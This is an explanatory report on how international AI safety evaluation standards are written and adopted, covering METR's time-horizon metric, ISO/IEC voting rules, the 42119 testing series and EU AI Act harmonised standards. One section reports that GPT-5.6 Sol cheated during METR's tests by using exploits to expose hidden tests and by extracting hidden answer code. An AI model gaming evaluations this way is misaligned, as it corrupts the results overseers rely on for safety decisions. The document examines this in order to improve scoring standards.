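# How international AI safety evaluation standards get adopted

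## What is an AI safety evaluation standard, and when has it been adopted?

An AI safety evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to test an AI system for dangerous abilities or failures, how to score the results, or how to report them. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers all run such tests, but they often use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. International standards organisations, a network of government AI institutes, summits and the United Nations have all taken up AI safety, and they produce very different texts. A few of these texts end up in law, and many remain advice. Saying that a body or company has "adopted" one can mean at least four things.

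*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, argues that using similar evaluations everywhere would save companies money across borders, even where one country requires the tests and another leaves them voluntary. Shared methods also matter for safety, because a government that wants to know whether a model can help someone attack a power grid needs an answer that does not depend on who ran the test.

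### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of what a model or system can do, where it is vulnerable and what effects it may have, before or after release. One example is testing whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation that uses a fixed set of inputs and a fixed scoring method, such as a set of graduate-level science questions with an answer key. In red teaming, people or automated agents attack the system and adapt their inputs as they go, for instance by trying different stories until a chatbot explains how to build a weapon.

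Practitioners use the words "evaluation" and "benchmark" inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), people in the industry who talk about "evals" mostly mean benchmarks. *Best Practice*, a guide from the nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks. Its footnote warns that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. (The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.) So two testers can both report an evaluation of the same model after doing quite different amounts of work.

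Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. For example, a model that refuses half the questions in a chemistry test will score badly even if it can answer them, so the tester rewords the instructions until the refusals stop before measuring. The Network warns that a tester who does too little elicitation will miss abilities the model has, and one who does it carelessly will fit the setup to the test questions.

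The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) formally define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes this definition. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues by an important interest. EN 18286, a European standard on how AI providers should manage quality, fits the definition. People who work on AI policy often use "evaluation standards" more loosely to include guidance such as the Network's, which was agreed among government institutes rather than produced by a standards body.

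A safety norm is a shared expectation of conduct, whether or not it is written into law, for example that developers should let outsiders test powerful models before release. According to the *five-step roadmap*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Microsoft. The norm concerns whether a test takes place, while an evaluation standard specifies what the testers do and how they count the results.

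### One model, three scores

A June 2026 test of a single model shows how much a result can depend on the method of counting. METR, a third-party evaluator (a research organisation that tests models it did not develop), tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

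To find the number, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. It then connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and lets it act in many steps, and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for cheating, and every run counts as a pass or a fail. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

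p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human the time t, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so that with β at 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have an 80% horizon of three.

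At the review stage, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

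METR usually marks such runs as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting the same runs as successes raises the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left.

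Counting a stolen answer as a failure is reasonable because the model has not done the task, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have completed the task without cheating. Counting it as a success makes some sense if the worry is computer attacks, where finding the loophole is the relevant skill, but the result then no longer describes the work that the human experts were timed on. Discarding the runs avoids having to choose between success and failure, but it also loses the evidence they contain.

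The choice also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. A reporting standard would still have to specify what readers should be told about such terms.

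### What a standard would have to fix

Many decisions besides the treatment of cheating affect the measured horizon, including the choice of tasks. METR (2026) estimates that the mix of tasks alone often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The differences are much larger outside software. A post by one of the original researchers (METR, 2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by sight.

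Of the 31 tasks in the current set that last eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five and used estimates for the rest. METR averages human times using the geometric mean, and the ordinary arithmetic mean would raise the averages by about 25%.

The fitted curve can lower a model's score when its results improve. When METR counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than fifteen minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks and became steeper. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the same model's horizon from just under twelve hours to a little over seven, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

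Most of these shifts stay within METR's very wide confidence intervals, but the rule on cheating changed Sol's figure by a factor of more than twenty. The METR researcher thinks the long-run trend matters more than any one model's value, and that consistency mattered most for human times. That approach works well for one organisation tracking its own results over the years, but it does not help a regulator who has to compare figures from two testers or wants to write a threshold in hours into a rule.

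It is less clear whether the science is ready for such a rule. NIST's 2024 plan listed testing methods among the topics that were urgent and ready for standardisation, but said some sub-topics needed more study. It also cautioned that a standard written ahead of the science could be unhelpful or even incoherent. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The later assessment fits the Sol result better. The Network advises testers to search their records for cheating but gives no rule for scoring the runs where they find it, and its guide does not cover tests of AI agents, the kind METR runs.

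A standard should not fix every detail of an evaluation. The Network wants scoring to be the same for every model, but it allows prompts to differ when the aim is to learn what a model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may be a poor test of another.

### Four meanings of "adopted"

"Adopted" can mean four things when applied to a standard. A standards body may approve the text, as in Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, which records an approval on 12 July 2026. States or firms may endorse the text by signing it or promising to follow it. A law may refer to it, so that following it has legal consequences. Finally, organisations may use the standard in practice, which is what NIST means when it writes in its 2024 plan that most standards have to be adopted voluntarily to be effective. Any of these can happen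 without the next.

EN 18286 is an example, although it covers how a provider organises its work, not how to score a model. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, wrote it to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first published standard of its kind. It had no special legal effect at that stage. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), CEN-CENELEC still expected the European Commission to cite it in the EU's Official Journal "later in 2026".

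The citation matters because EN 18286 is a harmonised standard, which the European bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission restates in its request, high-risk AI systems that conform to a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal are presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, three months after the approval.

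Even then, nobody had to use the standard, because following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, had also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. So in mid-October the law referred to a standard whose main use was to help companies meet duties that did not yet apply. We can't tell from either date how many companies have changed the way they work.

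Organizations can also follow a standard before it is formally approved or legally required. METR applies its rule on cheating without waiting for a standards body to approve it, and the developers that work with CAISI do so under voluntary agreements. Endorsement can also happen on its own, since a government can sign the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 on AI safety and security without changing any domestic law.

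### The forums

Where a proposal starts partly determines which of these meanings of "adopted" it can meet. In ISO and IEC, each country has one national body, and a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), handles AI. ISO explains that national bodies that join a committee as participating members (P-members) must vote on its drafts, and ISO (2020) sets the majority a draft needs. The other forums work quite differently.

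| Forum | Who decides | By what rule | What kind of text results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National bodies, one for each country | Two-thirds of P-members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast against | International Standard; voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| CEN and CENELEC | National standards organisations of the EU countries and some neighbours | A weighted vote, in which larger countries count for more | European Standard; some become harmonised standards with legal effect |
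| ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications | Member states, with companies taking part in the drafting | Mostly agreement without a vote; member states have the last word on texts with regulatory implications | Recommendation; voluntary unless national law requires it |
| The Network | Government institutes from nine countries and the EU | No voting rule in its guide | Best-practice guidance; voluntary |
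| Summits | Each government for itself | No vote; a government signs or stays out | Sign-on declaration; not legally binding |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | One vote each, though many resolutions pass without a vote | Resolution; generally not legally binding |

The European route is the only one of the six with a built-in process for giving an approved text legal effect, and that effect applies only in the EU market. The Network's members are among the few participants in the table that test frontier models themselves, but their guidance is not binding. Developers would have to run many of the tests, but they have no vote of their own in ISO or IEC. A company such as OpenAI that wants particular wording in an international standard has to work mainly through the experts a national body sends.

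## How does a proposal become an ISO/IEC standard?

To become an ISO/IEC standard, a proposal must first win a vote of national bodies. A group of experts then drafts the standard, and the finished text must win at least one more vote. Proposals on testing AI normally go to SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee for information technology. SC 42 first met in April 2018 and also works on data, trustworthiness and governance (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US national body, as SC 42's secretariat, which handles administration.

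The rules have just changed. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) announced that a single edition of the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements from 5 October 2026. The new edition keeps the voting thresholds for a full International Standard but changes the deadlines and some roles.

### Who votes and who writes

Experts write the drafts of a standard, and national bodies vote on them. Under the rules of ISO/IEC (2026), a P-member may abstain, but if it fails to vote at all and does not answer a reminder satisfactorily within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. O-members receive documents and can comment and attend meetings. Every national body may vote on the late drafts of an International Standard, even if it does not belong to the committee.

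The experts sit in a working group. P-members appoint most of them, but they act in a personal capacity. If ANSI appointed an engineer from OpenAI, for example, she would argue for her own view in the group, while ANSI would decide how the United States votes. (Her own view and her employer's may be hard to tell apart.)

The committee appoints a convenor to run the working group for terms of up to three years. The convenor has to set aside any national position. Each text has a project leader, who manages it until publication. An editor may rewrite the text but has to follow the group's instructions. The new rules make the editor optional, and if there isn't one, the project leader does the rewriting.

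Outside organisations can join as liaisons. SC 42's category A liaisons include the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks. They can propose new work and appoint experts, but cannot vote.

### The stages, and who can stop a text

An optional first stage, the preliminary work item, lets a committee study a subject that is not yet mature enough for a standard. The item lapses if it does not lead to a formal proposal within 24 months.

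The process formally starts with a **new work item proposal**. The proposer names a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. P-members then vote by correspondence, usually over 12 weeks. At least two-thirds of those voting must be in favour, and at least five of the supporters must send experts (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). A proposal with enough votes can therefore still fail if too few supporters send experts. A vote against counts only if the national body gives a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good.

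The working group then writes a **working draft**. There is no vote on it, and the stage lasts until the experts reach consensus. No country can formally block the text at this point, but experts who keep disagreeing can delay it until its time limit expires. If the experts agree to widen the scope, two-thirds of the committee's voting P-members must confirm the change.

Next, the committee's members receive a **committee draft** and have eight to 16 weeks to comment. A national body might ask for a clearer definition of "red teaming", for instance, or want a requirement turned into a recommendation. The committee has to respond to every comment, a process called comment resolution, and the secretariat circulates a list of what the committee did about each one before the draft moves on. The chair decides whether there is enough agreement to go on. Two P-members who object to the secretariat's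 plan can force a meeting, but they cannot veto the draft. The chair may skip this stage if the working group already agrees.

The **draft international standard** goes to all national bodies for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the P-members' votes are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. National bodies may not make a yes vote conditional on changes, so a body that finds the text unacceptable has to vote no and give technical reasons. If the draft fails, the chair can put a revised draft to another vote, return it to the committee for comments, or turn it into a weaker kind of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

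If the draft passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the working group makes technical changes in response to comments, the chair can either repeat the vote or issue a **final draft**. National bodies have six weeks to vote on the final draft under the same thresholds, and its technical content can no longer change. If they reject it, it goes back to the committee.

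**Publication** follows within six weeks of approval, without another vote, but a patent can delay it. If following the standard requires using a patented invention, ISO and IEC normally wait to publish until the patent's owner states whether it will license the invention on reasonable terms.

Under the new rules, the office of ISO or IEC also cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months. A project for an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months.

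### What consensus means

A text advances by consensus until the formal votes on the late drafts. ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest, reached through a process that tries to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Opposition counts as "sustained" only if the opponents state their objection at meetings with minutes and keep to it, and the objection is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. The committee's leadership then decides, case by case, whether the opponents represent an "important" part of the interests concerned.

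Suppose a consumer organisation and two national bodies insist that companies publish their red-teaming results, while everyone else wants to keep them confidential. If the chair decides that the objectors are not important enough to count as sustained opposition, the committee records their view and proceeds. If the chair decides that they are important enough, the chair has to try in good faith to settle the dispute, but does not have to succeed. The Directives state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objectors can still appeal.

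The consensus rule keeps one participant from blocking everyone else, but it gives the chair a lot of discretion. Chairs have no vote and must set aside their national position. If consensus on a revised committee draft is in doubt, two-thirds of the voting P-members (participating members) can settle it. Still, a company that dislikes a proposed test may do better by persuading several important participants to object early than by waiting for the ballot, where only national bodies vote.

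### How a draft can win two-thirds and still lose

A draft international standard has to pass two tests:

P-member votes in favour ÷ all P-member votes ≥ 2/3

all votes against ÷ all votes cast ≤ 1/4

Abstentions do not count in either of them, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments.

Suppose P-members vote 19 to 8 in favour of a draft, and three O-members also vote yes. The draft has 70.4% of the P-members' votes, more than the required two-thirds. But it fails because 8 of the 30 votes cast (26.7%) are negative, which is over the one-quarter limit.

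The draft would pass if one P-member switched from no to yes, because only 7 of 30 votes (23.3%) would then be negative. It would also pass if one opponent abstained, leaving 7 negative votes out of 29 (24.1%), or if two more O-members voted yes, making it 8 out of 32 (exactly 25%).

If only P-members vote, the one-quarter test is harder to pass than the two-thirds test, because it requires three yes votes for every no instead of two. The two-thirds test decides the result only when other national bodies add enough yes votes to bring the negative share down to one-quarter or less. Their no votes can also defeat a draft that most P-members support. If P-members vote 21 to 6 in favour and two O-members vote no, the draft fails because 8 of 29 votes (27.6%) are negative, although nearly 78% of the voting P-members voted for it.

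Supporters therefore have good reason to ask countries with doubts to abstain. The Directives encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack a national consensus or enough expertise on the subject.

JSA, the Japanese standards association, explains that when two committees shared a project, only the lead committee's P-members used to count towards the two-thirds, while the partner committee's P-members counted only in the one-quarter test. In 2026, ISO decided to combine the P-members of all the committees involved and give each country one vote.

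### Quicker and weaker documents

ISO and IEC also publish documents that need less agreement than an International Standard.

| Document | What it can contain | How it starts | Final approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Requirements | Two-thirds of voting P-members, plus enough experts | Two-thirds of voting P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Technical specification | Requirements on a subject still under development | Usually the same as for an International Standard | Two-thirds of voting P-members |
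| Publicly available specification | Requirements for which the market has an urgent need | A simple majority of voting P-members, or the chair's decision if an outside body has already published the text | A simple majority of voting P-members |
| Technical report | Information only | A simple majority of voting P-members, plus enough experts | A simple majority of voting P-members |

The draft that failed by 19 votes to 8 would pass as a technical specification, because the one-quarter test does not apply. It would also pass sooner, because a technical specification can go directly from the working draft to a single eight-week vote.

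A technical specification can require testers to do something, such as recording every prompt they use, while a technical report can only describe what testers do. But committees can publish competing technical specifications on the same subject, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard. This is a serious weakness for AI testing, because two specifications could require testers to count the same runs differently, which wouldn't help a buyer compare two models. DIN, the German standards institute, sells technical specifications under the label "Pre-standard", and its *Artificial intelligence* (2025) uses that label for one on testing AI systems.

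A publicly available specification lasts at most six years. After that, the committee has to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

### Why an ISO standard matters in trade

One reason to aim for a full International Standard is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement generally requires governments to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose. If a country made importers test AI-equipped medical devices with its own red-teaming method when an international standard for this existed, its trading partners could demand to know why it did not use the standard.

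The WTO committee responsible for the agreement has set out six principles for judging whether a standard is international. ISO/IEC list them as transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and the "development dimension", which concerns the needs of developing countries. The Directives are meant to protect these principles, which helps explain why the procedure has so many ballots and why committees have to answer every comment. A method that a few laboratories agree among themselves might be better science, but they would find it harder to claim that it is an international standard.

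How much this matters for frontier AI is uncertain. The agreement covers goods, but many people use models such as GPT-5.6 Sol as an online service. A technical specification may also carry less weight in a trade dispute than a full International Standard.

ISO and IEC have also made promises about AI standards together with ITU. On 2 December 2025 they issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four commitments:

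1. to include "socio-technical dimensions" in standards, in other words how a technology and the people around it affect each other;
2. to understand better how standards and human rights bear on one another;
3. to strengthen an inclusive community, with many kinds of participants, that develops and applies AI standards;
4. to work more with both governments and companies on building AI skills and capacity.

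The commitments are quite general, and none sets a deadline, names a testing method or changes who votes. A civil society group could cite the human rights commitment when asking for a change to a draft, but the committee could still reject the change.

### The case of ISO/IEC 42119-8

The proposal closest to an evaluation standard for today's chatbots is ISO/IEC 42119-8. It covers benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, and aims to make results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal comes from Singapore, where two government agencies promoted it in April 2026 in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The agencies are IMDA, which regulates media and digital technology, and EnterpriseSG, which promotes Singapore's businesses and standards. The proposal builds on tools that IMDA had already developed, including a starter kit for testing the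 safety and reliability of applications based on language models.

The two agencies call it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. That slightly overstates its status, since ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists the project as a technical specification. If it remains one, a 19-to-8 vote, as in the example above, would be enough to approve it.

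The announcement also makes the project look newer than it was. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* gives the project's start date as 12 September 2025, so SC 42 had accepted the work about seven months before Singapore announced that it had proposed the standard. Singapore made the announcement for SC 42's 17th plenary, held there from 20 to 24 April 2026, where the agencies expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts to discuss the proposal.

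The document will cover definitions, requirements and guidance for assessing "prompt-based text-to-text" systems, which take written instructions and produce written answers. It treats safety as one part of quality and also covers how to interpret and document the results. A company testing a customer service chatbot could use it to plan an attack on the chatbot and report what happened. It would probably help less in deciding how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

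MLCommons is helping to develop the text. It runs MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for computing performance, and AILuminate, which tests safety. The consortium wants the standard to address what makes a benchmark useful, how to make one comprehensive but still practical, and how to keep it relevant as AI improves. MLCommons has more experience with these questions than most national bodies. It also stands to gain, because a standard that describes a good benchmark in terms close to its own would help its products. MLCommons openly cites the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" to explain why it takes part.

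Outsiders can't easily find out what the experts disagree about. ISO restricts SC 42's working documents to people with an account, and it does not publish the comments on 42119-8 alongside the project's entry. The questions MLCommons raises show which parts are difficult, but not which countries are on which side. This is a drawback for a standard about trustworthy testing, because readers of the final text will not be able to tell whether a weak requirement reflects weak evidence or a compromise.

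The plenary did not move the project to a new stage. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at stage 20.00, the code for a newly registered project, although according to its entry a working group has prepared a draft. DIN still listed it as an approved work item in July. If ISO counts the 36 months from September 2025, the project has until September 2028 to reach its approval vote. It can't get the 12-month extension, which is only for International Standards.

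### The rest of the 42119 series

Part 8 is one of several AI testing documents from a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) is the general guide. It applies ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an existing series of software testing standards, to AI systems. Under this guide, testers should choose their methods according to the risks. Anyone can buy it for 159 Swiss francs.

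Part 3 covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and is fit for its purpose. It describes methods including simulation, evaluation and mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. Parts 2 and 3 both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples.

Part 7, which is still in development, covers red teaming. *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, an entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), describes guidance that applies to any AI technology, from identifying risks and ways of attacking a system to planning and carrying out the attack. Part 8 is supposed to build on this guidance for text generators, so a delay to Part 7 could also disrupt Part 8.

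All four parts are technical specifications. That makes sense for such a young field, but it means none of them has had to pass the stricter vote for an International Standard.

### Is the process too slow for AI?

ISO standards typically go through several years of review and ballots, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), a trade report on the April plenary. A common objection to ISO standards for AI is that the technology will have changed before the committee finishes.

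The dates in the 42119 series mostly support the objection. In April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, SC 42 agreed to put a project on verification and validation to a vote. The resulting document, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025), was in final production three and a half years later, in October 2025. Part 7 entered the work programme in April 2025, and DIN still listed it as an approved work item 16 months later, in August 2026.

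Voting takes up only a small part of this time. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), the final draft of the general guide, gives an eight-week voting period, from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO published the guide that November. Even for an International Standard that goes through every stage once, the default periods for votes and comments add up to 38 weeks: 12 for the proposal, eight for the committee draft, 12 for the draft standard and six for the final draft. Most of the remaining time goes into writing the text, dealing with comments and preparing documents, so shorter ballots alone would not make much difference.

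The best defence of the process is that people need this time to settle their disagreements. The Directives treat consensus as necessary for standards to be widely accepted and used, and call for enough time to resolve serious technical disputes before the approval stage. A testing method that both American and Chinese laboratories accept may be worth more than one that only its authors use, even if it takes three years rather than three months.

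The rules also allow standards to move faster than this series has so far. If an outside organisation has already published a testing method, a committee chair can put it to an eight-week vote as a publicly available specification, and a simple majority of the voting P-members is enough to approve it. A committee can also start revising an International Standard while national bodies are still voting on the draft of the first edition.

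The new 36-month limit should add some pressure. ISO (2026) describes it as a single, stricter timeline that replaces several development tracks. The limit has one sensible exception, for time spent on "interlaboratory testing". For AI, such testing could mean that several institutes run the same evaluation on the same model and check whether their scores agree. A committee that did this before approving a method would have much better grounds for recommending it.

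Whether a three-year process is too slow depends on what the document contains. It is clearly too slow for a fixed list of test questions, which could leak into training data or become too easy before the committee finished commenting on it. It is also a poor way to set a threshold based on what the best models can do this year. But a requirement to record prompts, report uncertainty and explain how testers handled cheating would still be useful after several new generations of models.

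Part 8 is more exposed to delay because its scope is limited to systems that turn text into text, while METR and others already have to test agents. The working group's experts could ask to extend the document to agents, but two-thirds of the voting P-members would have to agree, and the extra work would have to fit into the same 36 months.

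## How does a European standard or code gain legal force?

A European standard on AI gains legal force when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. By late October 2026, the Commission had cited just one standard for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have no harmonised standards yet. Their developers can instead sign a Code of Practice, which took much less time to write but gives them weaker legal protection.

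### From request to citation

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act works the same way. It requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but does not say how to measure accuracy.

The process starts with a request from the European Commission. The Commission sent one to CEN and CENELEC on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, and both accepted it, according to the amended request that replaced it in 2025.

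A joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, then writes the drafts. CEN and CENELEC set it up in June 2021, and national standards bodies appoint its experts. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission lists seven of its officials as observers on the committee. They attend meetings and explain the law but do not vote or write the text. CEN and CENELEC must also report to the Commission every six months.

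The finished draft then goes to public enquiry, where anyone with an interest can comment on it through a national body. For example, a German hospital could write to DIN if it found a record-keeping rule unworkable. After the enquiry, the national members of CEN and CENELEC hold the weighted formal vote.

The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the law's requirements, using a checklist it agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A standard that let each tester decide how to count cheating would have trouble meeting the first criterion. METR got three very different figures for Sol depending on how it counted cheating.

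Another criterion is that requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A quality management system is by definition about the company, so the Commission presumably did not apply this criterion literally to EN 18286, which covers such systems.

The Commission sometimes hires outside consultants for these assessments, but it chose to use its own staff for the AI Act. About a dozen officials practised in February 2025 by reviewing all the existing drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. This early review was useful because, according to the Commission, standards often failed their final assessment when it relied on consultants and learned of the defects late.

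If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from the presumption of conformity. Any other provider has to show another way that it meets the law, which can be hard. In the letter opening her inquiry, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho notes that following harmonised standards can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

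If an EU government or the European Parliament objects that a cited standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

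### EN 18286 and the international standard it did not copy

EN 18286 covers quality management systems, the written procedures and responsibilities a company uses to make sure its products meet the law. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have such a system, with procedures for testing the AI before, during and after development. A company that sells software for screening job applicants therefore needs a documented plan for testing it.

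By September 2025, JTC 21's members had submitted more than 1,100 comments on the draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC approved the standard in July 2026. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 cited it in October, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The process had taken almost three years and five months from the first request.

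The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems from 2023, but ruled it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act. Using it might have been quicker, but the Commission found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in the purpose of their management systems.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition, the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad and which an organisation usually judges against its own objectives. A bank's loan approval system might serve the bank's objectives well while wrongly rejecting thousands of applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but a company could meet the standard and still accept more harm to other people than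 the law allows.

JTC 21 nevertheless accepted a proposal to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 directly as a European document, with 21 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. It could do this because a European standard does not have to support a law. A company can use the document to organise its work or reassure customers, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity.

News reports can make it easy to miss the difference between adopting a standard and citing it in the Official Journal. In November 2026, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed an announcement by China's market regulator in *ЕС възприе китайски стандарт за качеството на данните при изкуствения интелект*. The regulator said the EU had adopted an international data quality standard developed under Chinese leadership, and that it would be an important technical basis for assessing conformity with European requirements.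 The standard could be useful for that purpose, but it will not give companies a presumption of conformity unless the Commission also cites it in the Official Journal.

### The standards that are still missing

The two drafts that matter most for safety testing are much further behind. One covers risk management, which includes deciding what dangers a company has to look for. The other covers accuracy and robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep performing well in the conditions where people use it. This second draft is the closest JTC 21's programme comes to a general evaluation standard for high-risk AI.

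In September 2025, ETUC reported that the risk management draft had received more than 1,300 comments, which the experts had just begun to work through. Including the comments on EN 18286, they had at least 2,400 to address. At five minutes each, this would take 200 hours of meetings. The experts had also decided to remove a catalogue of risks from the draft and publish it separately.

Accuracy and robustness were originally part of a broader draft on trustworthiness. The working group split that draft in two so that the parts that were further along, on human oversight, transparency and logging, would not have to wait. This was sensible for the schedule, but it meant the part on measuring performance would come later. JTC 21 is also taking part in ISO/IEC 23282, an ISO-led project on how to evaluate systems that process human language. That project covers the quality of a system's results,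 which may not reveal much about whether someone could misuse the system.

Neither of the two main drafts was finished a year later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard for the Act and describes the rest as still under development. CEN and CENELEC had missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August.

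These delays helped postpone the law's main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making their start depend on whether standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained that December. The proposal, which became the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, also included latest possible start dates. The final law instead sets fixed dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

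Fixed start dates for laws are probably better. If a law's start depends on a standard, any company that dislikes the law has a reason to delay the standard. With a fixed date, though, the duties may start before all the standards are ready, and companies will then have to work out for themselves how to comply.

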